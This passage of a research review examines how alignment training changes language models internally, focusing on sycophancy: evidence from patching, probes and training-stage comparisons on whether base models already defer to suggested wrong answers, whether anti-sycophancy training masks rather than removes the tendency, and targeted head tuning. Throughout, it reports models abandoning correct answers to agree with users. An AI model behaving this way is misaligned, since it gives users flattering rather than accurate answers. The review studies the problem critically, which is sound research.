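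The weak effect of the late layers is puzzling, because replacing the entire residual stream after the last layer should give nearly the instruct model's own output. If this replacement hardly changes $\Delta \log p$, then the instruct model barely differs from the base model on this measure, and the gain from a middle-layer patch can't come from transferring that difference. Another possible explanation is that the patch replaced only some positions.

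The size of the effect raises a similar doubt. Patching layer 9 produced an average gain of about 160. If this is in units of log-probability, as the formula implies, the patch multiplied the odds of the preferred reply by *e* to the power of 160. Disrupting the model could produce such a number. A reply's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so damage that makes every token less likely lowers the total more for longer replies. If the rejected replies were longer on average, the preferred ones would seem to gain. Chaudhury also patched in random activations as a control, but this would rule out the explanation only if the random patches disrupted the model to a similar degree. Dividing each log-probability by the length of the reply would be a simpler check.

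As further evidence, the study used LASSO, a form of regression that sets the coefficients of weak predictors to zero, to predict the gain from how far apart the two models' activations were at each layer. Only layer 8 kept a nonzero coefficient, and it was negative (−0.18), so pairs with a larger difference at layer 8 had smaller gains. This is the opposite of what one would expect if that difference contained the alignment. LASSO also tends to keep just one of several closely related predictors, and activations in neighbouring layers are closely related.

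Chaudhury then reduced the instruct model's activations at layer 9 to their four main directions of variation. Patching these in gave an average gain of 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full activations. Chaudhury states in the text that the four directions contain about 15 per cent of the variance, but gives a variance ratio of 0.986 in a table. If the higher figure is the share of variance, the four directions reproduce almost the whole vector, and the result reveals little about alignment. In either case, the directions describe the instruct model's activations as a whole, not what training changed. Applying the same reduction to the difference between the models' activations would test whether a few directions capture that change.

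The study covers only one pair of small models, and the paper describes the tuned model as trained with supervised fine-tuning in one place and with DPO in another. The study is therefore at most weak evidence that preference training in general acts through a middle layer.

### Comparing six alignment algorithms

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) applied six algorithms separately to Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B. PPO and GRPO are forms of reinforcement learning. PPO is the usual algorithm for RLHF, and GRPO scores several answers to the same prompt against each other. The other four, DPO, SimPO, ORPO and KTO, learn from existing answers. SimPO resembles DPO without the reference model, ORPO adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning, and KTO uses individual answers labeled good or bad. All three models were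 already instruct models, so the experiment measures the effect of additional preference training.

The researchers trained a probe at each layer to tell a preferred reply from a rejected one, using the vector at the final token. Preferences were easiest to read in the early-middle or middle-late layers, depending on the model. KTO made them easier to read, as did GRPO to a lesser extent, while PPO and SimPO made little difference. DPO and ORPO made them harder to read in Llama and Qwen.

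The researchers trained crosscoders, networks that learn a common set of features from the activations of two models, to see how the representations had changed. Most features were still present after training with each algorithm. After DPO, many of the shared features had changed direction, and after ORPO, many were weaker. The researchers link these changes to the fall in probe accuracy, but they didn't patch or ablate anything to test whether the changes affect behaviour.

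The models' scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and reasoning, suggest that probe accuracy is a poor guide to behaviour. DPO slightly raised Llama's average score, from 6.33 to 6.45, and Qwen's, from 7.35 to 7.39, even though preferences had become harder for probes to read. ORPO lowered Llama's score to 2.12 and Qwen's to 5.41, so the internal changes it caused may reflect damage to the models more than ORPO's normal effect.

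Sinha and colleagues suggest that training directly on pairs of answers interferes with the existing representation of preferences, while repeatedly improving the model's own answers does not. They place SimPO in the second category, but it learned from the same fixed pairs as DPO and still left the representation largely intact, which counts against their explanation. A further complication is that model families differed, with ORPO weakening one strongly active feature in Llama and Qwen but not in SmolLM.

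### What "localised" can mean

The findings are most consistent about what survives training. Llama's box-tracking heads kept their function, representations of facts from base models still worked in instruct models, and the toxic vectors remained in GPT-2 after DPO. The results on refusal show that not everything carries over fully. The findings are less consistent about where the changes occur, partly because the studies measure different things.

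Patching layer by layer measures the change accumulated up to each layer. If training had slightly altered every layer up to layer 8, a patch at layer 8 would transfer all those alterations together, so a peak there would not mean that layer 8 had changed more than the others.

The number of directions involved in a change is also separate from the number of components. In the toxicity experiments, about half of all MLP neurons helped shift the residual stream along one direction, so the change was highly concentrated in terms of directions but widely distributed across neurons.

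A probe can show where a model represents preferences without showing where training changed the model. For example, preferences may be easiest to read from a middle layer both before and after training. To find the layers that training altered, researchers could copy the weights of one layer at a time from the instruct model into the base model. Unlike an activation patch, this would exclude changes inherited from earlier layers, but a layer would still appear unimportant if its new weights work only in combination with other changed layers.

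## Does alignment training create sycophancy or amplify what was there?

Researchers disagreed about whether base models are sycophantic before anyone had compared their internals. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic's models with prompts in which a user mentions a view and then asks a question with two possible answers, one of which matches that view. One question was whether most recent research on open-ended text generation is on the wrong track. A model that ignored the user's view would choose the matching answer about half the time. The larger models chose it far more often, even without RLHF, and RLHF hardly changed the rate. This suggested that sycophancy comes mostly from pretraining.

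The result surprised nostalgebraist, who had named the logit lens, because there is no obvious reason for a base model to give the assistant in a dialogue the same views as the user. One of the same tests produced very different results on OpenAI's models. Three base models agreed with the user 48, 49 and 57 per cent of the time, and the larger ones were not clearly more sycophantic. Two models with post-training, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, agreed 95 and 93 per cent of the time.

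One suggested explanation is that Anthropic's "zero steps of RLHF" model was not a pure base model. Anthropic may already have trained it to behave as if its prompt began with fourteen conversations with a polite, helpful assistant.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found biases in human preference data that teach models to agree with users rather than give accurate information, according to Wang and colleagues' summary. Preference training could therefore increase sycophancy, but the finding doesn't show by how much.

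### Flips in five model families

The early tests often used questions with no right answer, and they did not always compare matched base and trained models. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided both problems by comparing the base and instruct versions of five models on questions from four datasets, including MMLU and TruthfulQA, plus a small fifth set for one type of cue. (A different Gupta led the study of early guesses in Pythia.)

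They added seven types of misleading cue to the questions. In the one closest to the opinion prompt, the user suggests a wrong answer. Two others begin with something that favours a wrong option, either an argument or a true but irrelevant fact. Three use solved examples that have wrong answers, share a surface feature that goes with one answer, or follow a pattern based on hindsight. The last adds a fabricated earlier turn in which the assistant chose the wrong option.

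Each prompt had a matching version without the cue. For the pairs where a model answered that version correctly, the researchers counted how often it switched to the suggested wrong answer when the cue was present and how often it kept the right one. The models had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning.

The table shows the number of flips, followed in brackets by flips as a percentage of all flipped and resisted pairs. The percentages are calculated from the study's published counts.

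| Model | All cues, base | All cues, instruct | Suggested answer, base | Suggested answer, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 (0.3%) | 5,953 (47%) | 2 (0.5%) | 896 (34%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62 (1.6%) | 5,222 (32%) | 12 (1.8%) | 425 (14%) |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 95 (6.6%) | 5,626 (50%) | 19 (8.4%) | 811 (37%) |
| OLMo-2-7B | 280 (7.6%) | 7,146 (65%) | 46 (7.2%) | 918 (43%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5,580 (54%) | 3,677 (24%) | 457 (25%) | 378 (13%) |

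Gupta and colleagues compare the raw counts of flips. In four families, the base model had between 0.2 and 3.9 per cent as many flips as the instruct model. Raw counts exaggerate the difference, because the base models answered fewer questions correctly and so had fewer chances to flip. Mistral's base model had 1.7 per cent as many flips as its instruct model, but its flip rate was about an eighth of the instruct model's. Even so, the difference in rates is very large in all four families.

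Qwen is the exception, because its base model had 1.52 times as many flips as the instruct model, and its flip rate on suggested answers was nearly twice as high. In this family, alignment training seems to have made the model less sycophantic. Gupta and colleagues point out that Qwen's developers used earlier instruct models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it, so the base model may have picked up habits from alignment-trained models, though their comparison can't test this.

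### Were the base models answering the questions?

The low flip rates in the other four families are informative only if the prompts test base models fairly. Each base model received the same text as its instruct version. One of the cues is an earlier assistant turn, so the text presumably included the chat template, which puts base models at a disadvantage.

A model that gave the same letter to every question would look perfectly resistant in this test. It would get some questions right by luck, and all of those would count as resisted because no cue would ever change its answer.

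The detailed counts suggest that this happened on at least one set of prompts. On the examples with the hindsight pattern, the base versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo each had 0 flipped and 81 resisted pairs. The instruct versions varied widely, with 33 flipped and 27 resisted in Llama but 75 flipped and 5 resisted in Mistral. Each base model probably repeated one letter throughout, since it is very unlikely that models from four developers would all know the answers to the same number of questions and never give way.

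Other results suggest that the base models did the task poorly. When the prompt contained a misleading argument, OLMo's base model had no flipped or resisted pairs because, according to Gupta and colleagues, base models rarely produce a usable answer letter on these prompts. They also trained a probe on the base models' activations from prompts without a cue, apparently to identify the correct letter. It scored between 0.52 and 0.61, where 0.5 is chance, so the vector at the last position contained little information about the right answer.

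The strict definition of a flip also excludes some effects of the cue. The paper reports a flip rate of 5.3 per cent for OLMo's base model among pairs it answered correctly without the cue. If that figure covers the same prompts as the 280 flips in the table, there were about 5,300 such pairs, and in about 1,600 of them the model switched to a wrong letter other than the one the cue suggested. These cases count as neither flipped nor resisted, though they far outnumber the flips.

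Wang and colleagues got different results with other prompts. The base models Pythia, OPT and Falcon agreed with a self-described beginner's wrong answer 51 to 91 per cent of the time. Random choice would give 25 per cent, so pretraining alone can produce a strong tendency to repeat a suggested answer letter.

These rates include questions the models could not answer, so they don't measure sycophantic agreement in the strict sense. With a beginner's opinion in the prompt, accuracy was 15 per cent in Pythia, 11 per cent in OPT and 3 per cent in Falcon. All are below chance, so the opinion turned some right answers into wrong ones, but many of those right answers may have been lucky guesses. The three models are also older than those in the table above and have less knowledge.

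The three models also agreed less when the opinion came from a third person, so a base model can respond differently to "I believe" and "they believe" without training on conversations with users.

Gupta and colleagues' flip counts show how base models behave in the study's format, but they are a poor guide to how readily the same models would follow a suggestion in ordinary text. It would help to repeat the test using plain text and a few solved examples without misleading cues, and to count only questions where the base model still picks the right answer when the labels are swapped.

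### Looking for the cue in the base models' activations

A base model might also represent a cue internally without acting on it. To look for this, Gupta and colleagues first needed a measure of cue-following in the instruct models. For each cue and dataset, they took the residual stream at the last position of every layer, joined these vectors into one long vector, and computed

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{flipped}} - \mu_{\text{resisted}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{flipped}} - \mu_{\text{resisted}} \rVert}$$

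where each $\mu$ is an average over the prompts in that group. A new prompt's score is its own vector's component along $d$, and a high score predicts a flip. They tested each direction on a dataset that had played no part in constructing it. The measure of success was the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen flipped prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen resisted one.

The average AUROC in the instruct models ranged from 0.69 in Mistral to 0.82 in Qwen. It stayed about the same when the researchers balanced the answer letters within the flipped and resisted groups, so the directions do not simply encode a particular letter.

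The directions also affect the models' answers, but the effect is small. Subtracting them from the residual stream restored the right answer in 7 to 20 per cent of flipped pairs, while random directions restored fewer than 5 per cent. In Mistral, subtracting them corrected 13 per cent of the flipped answers but made almost 10 per cent of the resisted ones wrong. The two groups are about the same size in this model, so overall accuracy rose only slightly. In a pilot test with written reasoning, the directions were much weaker and largely unrelated to those found without it.

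The same construction doesn't work on most base models because they have too few flips. Gupta and colleagues therefore sorted the prompts by whether the instruct model had flipped or resisted, ran the base model on those prompts, and calculated the direction from the base model's activations.

Such a direction might only separate hard questions from easy ones, since an instruct model may flip more often when it is less sure. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure on the twins without the cue. The difference between the two AUROCs is the part of the signal that depends on the cue. Averaged over the cues, this gap was between +0.01 and +0.09 in Llama, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral, and it was statistically significant in all but Mistral. In Qwen it was −0.03 and not significant.

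The averages hide a large difference between cues. The table gives the AUROCs averaged over the same four families and omits the hindsight cue because that cue used only one dataset.

| Cue | Instruct model | Base model | Base model, cue removed | Gap in base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.54 | +0.17 |
| Misleading argument | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.54 | +0.05 |
| Irrelevant fact | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.54 | +0.03 |
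| Wrong solved examples | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.50 | +0.02 |
| Examples with a shared feature | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.48 | +0.04 |
| Fabricated earlier answer | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.53 | −0.02 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that alignment training amplifies the signal three- to fivefold. But they subtract the control for question difficulty only from the base models' scores, then compare the result with the instruct models' advantage over random directions. For suggested answers, the cue that most resembles sycophancy, the base models scored 0.20 above chance and the instruct models 0.33, an increase of about 1.7-fold. AUROC also measures only how well a direction separates two groups, not how strongly it affects the model.

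The directions themselves were very different before and after training. Their average cosine similarity was 0.04 to 0.10 in the four families and 0.19 in Qwen. For comparison, directions for different cues in Llama's instruct model averaged about 0.07, while directions for the same cue on different datasets averaged 0.47. So in the four families, the base and instruct directions for a cue were hardly more similar than directions for two different cues.

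The borrowed labels limit what these results can establish. If a base model copied the user's suggested letter to the last position on every prompt, the letter would be present there in both the flipped and resisted prompts. The test could still return an AUROC of 0.5, because it measures only differences between the two groups. It can therefore miss this copying step, which the opinion heads perform.

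The depth of the signal supports the same conclusion. In Llama's instruct model, the signal was strongest at layer 17, where answer retrieval begins. By then the last position encodes whether the right answer or the suggested one has prevailed. The weak signal in base models shows that they contain little information about which prompts will make the instruct model change its answer, but they could still represent the user's suggestion.

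### One habit or several?

Alignment training might simply teach a model to give more weight to everything in its prompt. If so, the seven cues should share a direction. In Qwen's instruct model, four of them nearly do, with cosine similarities of 0.72 to 0.85. In Llama, only one of the six pairs among those four cues has a similarity above 0.10.

Even similar cues could have different directions. A suggested answer and a fabricated earlier answer both give the model a wrong option, but their directions had a similarity of −0.25 in Llama and at most 0.40 in any other model family. In both Llama and Qwen, a cue's own direction also predicted flips better than a direction built from all the other cues together.

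Steering separates the cues less clearly. In Llama, subtracting a cue's own direction restored 29 per cent of the flipped answers, and subtracting a different cue's direction restored 22 per cent on average. Subtracting a random direction restored under 1 per cent. The cues therefore share more of their effect on the answer than the cosine similarities suggest. The evidence is against a single direction for following the prompt, but alignment training could still have strengthened a process that several cues share.

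### Opinion heads before and after training

Chen and colleagues directly examined the components that bring a stated answer to the last position by repeating their patching experiments on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. They compared every head's normalised logit difference with its value in the instruct model.

The researchers had to change the prompts to suit a base model, which has no chat template. They also doubted that it would reliably take "I" to mean the user and "you" to mean the model. They gave it plain text ending in "The answer is (" and put the opinion just before that as a bare assertion, such as "The answer is (B)". The instruct model kept its chat template but received the same assertion.

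| | Early heads | Late heads |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the top ten of both models | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation between base and instruct effects | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Slope of instruct effects against base effects | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| Average effect of the top ten, base | 0.051 | 0.117 |
| Average effect of the top ten, instruct | 0.116 | 0.118 |

The scores for the early heads, which include the opinion heads, come from patching into the opinion run, while the scores for the late heads come from patching into the label-swapped run. In the last two rows, the top ten heads are the ten strongest in the instruct model.

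The late heads, which retrieve answers, were almost unchanged in the instruct model, but its ten strongest early heads had more than twice the effect they had in the base model. Chen and colleagues conclude that post-training amplifies the components that carry a stated opinion and leaves answer retrieval essentially unchanged.

The doubling is probably an overestimate. The ten heads were chosen because they had the highest scores in the instruct model, which favours heads that scored highly partly by chance. Such heads would tend to score lower in the base model even if training had changed nothing. The slope over all early heads avoids this selection and suggests an increase of about a third, though noise in the base model's scores would make the slope too low. Selecting the ten strongest heads in the base model and comparing their effects in both models would give a useful second estimate.

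The scores are normalised, so they would understate the increase if the assertion moved the instruct model's logits further than the base model's. Part of the difference could also come from the chat template, which only the instruct model received.

Chen and colleagues used only questions that met their criteria in both models, which means that both models flipped on every question. Their comparison therefore describes how a wrong answer reaches the output when a model flips, not how often models flip. They don't report the number of questions, but they presumably had enough to compare individual heads. In the chat-formatted test, base Llama never flipped on its 159 usable MMLU pairs with a suggested answer. This contrast again suggests that the format affects how often base models flip, although the wording also differed and Chen and colleagues chose the most persuasive of three wrong options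 for each question.

The base model's prompt states "The answer is (B)" without attributing it to a user, so a model that follows it may be treating the text as reliable. The experiment shows that pretraining produces heads that carry a stated answer forward, but not that the base model defers to users.

Pandey also reports shared structure in the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, where 7 of the top 15 heads for sycophancy prompts were also in the top 15 for false statements. This is about ten times the overlap expected by chance. Pandey concludes from this that alignment training strengthens an existing circuit.

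The overlap supports the claim that the structure was already there, but not that training strengthened it. In the main results, the corresponding overlap for Qwen2.5-1.5B is 11 of the top 19 heads, also about ten times chance. The model comes from the family whose 7B base version was the outlier in the flip counts, so it may not represent base models in general. These heads also seem to have a different function from the opinion heads.

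### How a small internal change could produce many flips

Gupta and colleagues describe the tendency to follow cues as "largely shaped by alignment tuning", while Chen and colleagues write that the mechanism is "not installed from scratch". These conclusions are compatible because the first is mainly about how often models flip and the second about which components are involved when they do.

A model either flips its answer or doesn't, so a moderate change in a few heads can greatly change the flip rate. As an invented example, suppose that without a stated opinion, the right answer leads the wrong one by 3 logits on most questions, and that in the base model a stated opinion reduces this lead by 2. The right answer still leads by 1, so the model hardly ever flips. If training doubles the effect of the opinion to 4 logits, the wrong answer leads by 1, and the model flips on most questions.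 Training would have raised the flip rate from near zero to very high without adding any new component.

For stated answers in Llama, alignment training is therefore better described as amplifying sycophancy than creating it. The heads that carry the answer exist before alignment training, the heads that retrieve an answer barely change, and a suggested answer is already clearly detectable in the activations of base models. It is less certain how much the sycophantic behaviour itself increases, because the base model's flip rate seems to depend heavily on prompt format.

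The case for amplification is weaker for some other cues. When the cue was a fabricated assistant turn, the test found no cue-dependent trace in the base models, although the instruct models were very susceptible to it, with OLMo's giving way to it about 99 per cent of the time. Sticking to what "the assistant" said earlier may require a notion of the assistant that the base models did not have, so alignment training may have created most of this effect. But the base-model test could have missed a representation of the fabricated answer, just as it could miss a representation of a user's suggestion.

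Alignment training reduced Qwen's flips, so Qwen fits neither description. Whether a model becomes more sycophantic may depend as much on what its developers put into each training stage as on alignment training itself.

### Supervised fine-tuning or preference training?

Sharma and colleagues' findings about preference data suggest that sycophancy should rise mainly during preference training. Comparing only base and instruct models can't test this. OLMo-2's developers released a checkpoint after each training stage, and Gupta and colleagues repeated their analysis on the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, the model after DPO and the final model. The final stage uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which depend on checks such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

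The largest change came with supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. Among pairs the model answered correctly without a cue, the share that flipped rose from 5.3 per cent in the base model to 57.7 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. The directions for predicting flips had an average AUROC of 0.755 at that stage and 0.759 in the final model. The average cosine similarity between the two sets of directions was 0.83.

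If the two analyses cover the same prompts, the training stages after supervised fine-tuning raised the flip rate by at most 7 percentage points, and may have lowered it. The final model flipped in 65 per cent of the pairs where it either flipped or resisted. Including pairs where it switched to another wrong answer could only lower that figure.

The jump during supervised fine-tuning is harder to interpret because the model also learns the chat format at this stage. A base model that struggles to answer in that format has little chance to flip its answer, so some of the increase may come from learning the task. The comparison between the supervised and final models doesn't have this problem, since both can answer chat prompts. The evidence that preference training added little is therefore stronger than the evidence that supervised fine-tuning created the tendency.

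Supervised fine-tuning can also pass on human preferences indirectly. Its example answers may already favour agreement if they come from chat models that have had preference training, or if people selected the answers they liked best. Much could depend on the examples. According to nostalgebraist's list, OpenAI's older models text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 had the same type of fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning, yet text-davinci-001 agreed with the user 60 per cent of the time and text-davinci-002 did so 95 per cent of the time.

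OLMo-2 is a single training lineage, and its DPO data may have rewarded agreement less than the data used to train other models. Researchers could patch the opinion heads in all four checkpoints, using the same plain-text prompts, to test whether the heads strengthen at the same stage that the flip rate rises.

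## What stays inside a model that has been trained to be less sycophantic?

Developers can also train a model to correct users who are wrong. If sycophancy then falls, the training may have weakened the steps that turn a user's opinion into an answer, or it may have left them intact and added something that outweighs them. The second outcome, often called masking, matters because an unusual prompt or a little further training could bring the sycophancy back. Pandey compares models before and after further training and argues that alignment training masks the mechanism of sycophancy without removing it.

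### From Llama-3.1 to Llama-3.3

Llama-3.3-70B is Meta's later version of Llama-3.1-70B, with the same base weights and new post-training. Pandey had users propose answers to trivia questions and counted how often each model agreed with a wrong one. The shared heads in the table are those ranked in the top 72 of 5,120 for both wrong opinions and false statements.

| | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.3-70B |
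|---|---|---|
| Agreement with wrong users (%) | 39 | 3.5 |
| Shared heads, as a fraction of the top 72 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Rise in agreement after removing the direction (points) | 10.5 | 27 |

The direction in the last row is the average residual-stream vector on prompts with a wrong opinion minus the average on prompts with a right one. Removing it raised agreement from 39 to 49.5 per cent in the older model and from 3.5 to 30.5 per cent in the newer one. Pandey concludes that the new training weakened a later step that produces agreement, while the signal that the user is wrong remained and became more influential.

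The numbers support the view that this signal survives, but calling this masking is misleading because the signal helps the model resist users who are wrong, as the shared heads seemed to do in Gemma-2-2B. Showing masking would also require evidence that the steps that produce agreement survived, such as those in the opinion heads, which Pandey's comparison tends to miss.

The larger effect in Llama-3.3 may mean that Meta's training changed the model's computation so that it acts on the signal more. Something else must have changed too, because Llama-3.3 with the direction removed still agreed with users who were wrong less often than the intact Llama-3.1 did.

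The effect also can't be attributed to the shared heads, because removing a direction from the residual stream deletes whatever any head or MLP wrote along it. When Pandey replaced only the shared heads' outputs with averages, agreement rose by 3.5 points in Llama-3.1 and 3 points in Llama-3.3, but neither change was statistically significant. Setting the heads to zero did shift Llama-3.3's logits considerably. The shared fraction is also limited because it compares two rankings within one checkpoint, so it would stay high even if the 51 shared heads in Llama-3.3 differed from those in Llama-3.1.

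A second pair consists of Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B, a chat model trained from Mistral using DPO. The correlation between the head rankings for wrong opinions and false statements barely changed, from 0.846 to 0.848, but Zephyr was 3.6 times as sycophantic as Mistral. Pandey presents the pair as a replication, and the overlap did again survive further training. But the pair can't show that training masks sycophancy, because sycophancy rose. The overlap stayed much the same when sycophancy fell elevenfold and when it more than tripled, so it is a poor measure of how sycophantic a model is.

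### Preference training against sycophancy

Meta's new post-training changed many things at once, so Pandey also ran a controlled experiment, using DPO to train Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-IT on 1,000 pairs of replies to trivia prompts. The preferred reply corrected the user when the user was wrong and agreed when the user was right, which kept the models from learning to disagree with everyone. A sham version used the same prompts but shuffled which reply was labeled as preferred, so the models received as many updates but had no consistent preference to learn.

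Pandey looked for internal changes by training a probe to separate wrong user opinions from right ones, then testing it on true and false statements that no user had endorsed. The last three columns give the probe's AUROC, where 0.5 is chance level.

| Model | Agreement before (%) | Agreement after (%) | Probe before | Probe after DPO | Probe after sham |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 28 | 2 | 0.844 | 0.836 | 0.843 |
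| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 52 | 28 | 0.674 | 0.648 | 0.676 |

Agreement fell by 93 per cent in Mistral and 46 per cent in Gemma, but the probe scores stayed within 0.05 of their starting values, a margin fixed in advance. The sham training shows that the preferences caused whatever small changes there were.

But a model trained to correct wrong users and confirm right ones has to tell the two apart, so it still needs the signal that the probe detects. The probe should therefore work after training whether DPO masked the tendency to agree or removed it.

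The overlapping confidence intervals that Pandey reports for the three conditions don't establish that the scores are equivalent. Equivalence requires the interval for the difference between two conditions to lie within the margin. The Gemma scores come from layer 14 of 26, although the paper gives layer 22 as the fixed position for its probes and reports a score of 0.83 there. A probe at layer 14 can't detect a change that DPO made in later layers. The training was also deliberately small, using LoRA to adjust only the matrices that compute the heads' queries and values, so full alignment training could change far more.

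One of Pandey's own results shows that DPO did change the role of the sycophancy direction in Mistral's computation, although the probe scores were almost identical before and after. Removing the direction increased the "lying gap", apparently a measure of how differently the model responds to true and false statements, by 11 per cent before DPO but reduced it by 18 per cent afterwards.

The evidence for masking so far comes from a single-author preprint that tested one pair of large models and two small ones. Pandey suggests that a surviving signal could make trained models fragile under prompts that restore agreement, but didn't test such prompts.

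### Fewer flips with the same influence

Masking in a stricter sense is possible, and researchers can measure it. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate how far a suggestion moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer. Without the suggestion, the model's own answer $\hat a$ leads the suggested answer $x$ by

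$$\text{gap}_0 = \log p_0(\hat a) - \log p_0(x)$$

They measure the same gap with the suggestion in the prompt and call the difference the push:

$$\text{push} = \text{gap}_0 - \text{gap}_{\text{suggestion}}$$

The answer can flip to $x$ only if the push is at least as large as $\text{gap}_0$. Suppose Helium leads Hydrogen by 3 and the user's opinion has a push of 4, so the model flips. If further training raises the lead to 6 and leaves the push at 4, Helium still leads by 2 and the model keeps its answer. The flip rate would fall to zero even though the opinion has as much influence as before.

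Across 13 checkpoints from five training lineages, Yao and colleagues found that post-training makes models firmer, meaning their preferred answer starts with a larger lead over the alternatives. This larger lead could account for part of any drop in sycophancy, including the one in Llama-3.3. Yao and colleagues therefore sort questions into five groups by the size of the lead and compare the effect of suggestions within each group. The same comparison between the two Llama models would show whether wrong opinions push Llama-3.3 less or whether it only starts from a larger lead.

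Firmness protects against some kinds of user pressure better than others. When a user objected to a model's answer and suggested another, most of the post-trained models gave up firmly held answers nearly as often as loosely held ones. A model that became less sycophantic only by becoming firmer might therefore resist an opinion stated with the question but still give in when the user objects to its answer.

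Yao and colleagues also found that a claim in the prompt already influenced every base model, and that a claim from a professor had more influence than one from an unreliable source. This fits with the opinion heads in base Llama. The base models largely did not give way to a bare objection, but every post-trained checkpoint did, so training against sycophancy may have to undo behaviours with different origins.

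### A model made sycophantic on purpose

An experiment on Qwen3-8B, described in a series of blog posts, provides some independent evidence for masking. The first post, *I Trained an AI to Be Sycophantic*, reports that fine-tuning the model on 3,236 sycophantic replies raised its overall sycophancy rate from 0.256 to 0.467. DPO on honest and sycophantic replies to the same prompts then lowered it to 0.268. The share of correct answers that the model abandoned after a challenge rose from 26 to 60 per cent with fine-tuning and returned to 26 per cent after DPO.

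Probes were trained on the sycophantic model to predict from the prompt whether its reply would be sycophantic. Averaged over layers, they scored 0.677 on the model after DPO and 0.611 on the original Qwen. When both models were then fine-tuned again on the sycophantic replies, the DPO model was more sycophantic after 5 steps than the original was after 50.

The fast relearning is better evidence for masking than anything in the Llama comparison, because the old behaviour was easier to bring back than to create. But the original Qwen is an imperfect control, since it had not been trained on these prompts or replies. The other model had been trained on the sycophantic replies, and then again during DPO with those replies as the rejected answers. This earlier exposure to the text could partly explain why it relearned faster. A better control would be a model first trained on honest replies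 to the same prompts.

The training method also seems to matter. The sixth post, *My Best Alignment Fix Didn't Remove Sycophancy*, compares several ways of reducing sycophancy in a new sycophantic version of Qwen. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, lowered the sycophancy rate to 0.169. The rate fell to 0.166 with DPO when a 72-billion-parameter model had revised the preferred answers according to written principles. The old probes scored 0.651 on the GRPO model, about the same as on the original Qwen (0.661), and 0.701 on the DPO model.

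When new probes were trained separately on each treated model, the best one for the DPO model scored 0.877, higher than the best one for the sycophantic model (0.853), while the best one for the GRPO model scored 0.731. The coming reply was therefore easier to predict from the model's activations after DPO than when the model was sycophantic, and harder after GRPO, even though the two methods had almost the same effect on behaviour.

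These differences are modest compared with the variation between experiments. The old probes scored 0.611 on the original Qwen in the first post and 0.661 in the sixth. That gap is nearly as large as the one the first post reports between the DPO model and the original. The posts cover only one model, and the author notes that probes can't show whether the model uses what they detect.

A large internal change does not guarantee a better model either. According to *The Best Fix Left the Faintest Trace*, the fourth post, IPO (a variant of DPO) restructured the model more deeply than DPO or SimPO and produced the worst behaviour of the three.

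### Training only the heads linked to sycophancy

If researchers know which components produce sycophancy, they can try to train only those components. Chen, Huang and colleagues used path patching to find such attention heads in Llama-2 and Mistral chat models, then trained only those heads, a method they named pinpoint tuning.

They selected the heads with the largest effect on apologies, taking 32 in models with 7 billion parameters, 64 in the 13-billion model and 192 in the 70-billion one. They had settled on how many to select by trial on the 13-billion model. They then ran ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the selected heads and froze all the other weights, including every MLP. In the training dialogues, the assistant stood by its first answer if it was right, and apologised and corrected it if it was wrong.

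The table compares this with fine-tuning every weight on the same data. The middle columns show how often the model refused to apologise and how often it kept a correct answer after being challenged. GSM8K tests arithmetic and HumanEval tests programming. All results are percentages.

| Model | Training | No apology | Right answer kept | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | none | 0.1 | 18.9 | 33.9 | 23.2 |
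| Llama-2-13B | all weights | 61.6 | 84.1 | 25.3 | 18.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 64 heads | 71.9 | 86.7 | 35.5 | 20.7 |
| Mistral-7B | none | 4.7 | 63.6 | 42.6 | 29.3 |
| Mistral-7B | all weights | 52.5 | 78.5 | 32.5 | 20.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 heads | 69.7 | 84.7 | 43.8 | 36.0 |

Pinpoint tuning changed about 1.3 per cent of the weights in Llama-2-13B and 0.5 per cent in Mistral. It matched or beat full fine-tuning on sycophancy in all four models tested and did much less damage to other abilities.

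Full fine-tuning is a weak baseline, though, because it cut Mistral's score on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, from 66 to 8 per cent. Random answers would score far higher, so the model had probably stopped answering in the expected form. LoRA also changes few weights but isn't confined to selected heads, and it preserved Llama-2-13B's abilities at least as well as pinpoint tuning. The LoRA-tuned model scored 37.9 per cent on GSM8K and kept 79.7 per cent of its right answers after a challenge. Other abilities may therefore survive mainly because the change is small, wherever it is made.

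Chen, Huang and colleagues also trained 64 random heads in Llama-2-13B, repeating this five times. These models kept 74 per cent of their right answers on average, compared with 19 per cent before training and 87 per cent with the selected heads. Training random heads thus gave about four-fifths of the improvement, so most of the benefit didn't depend on selecting the heads. Selection did make training more efficient, since the top 32 heads alone reached 77 per cent.

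After tuning, the researchers repeated the path patching. The effect of one of the strongest heads, in layer 16 of Llama-2-13B, had fallen from 3.77 to 0.64 per cent, and the effects of the other leading heads had also shrunk. This suggests that training weakened the route they had found rather than merely outweighing it. But the score measures how much a head influences the choice between apologising and standing firm, and that influence might shrink in any model that had learned to stand firm. Repeating the measurement after training random heads would show whether the drop depends on training this head.

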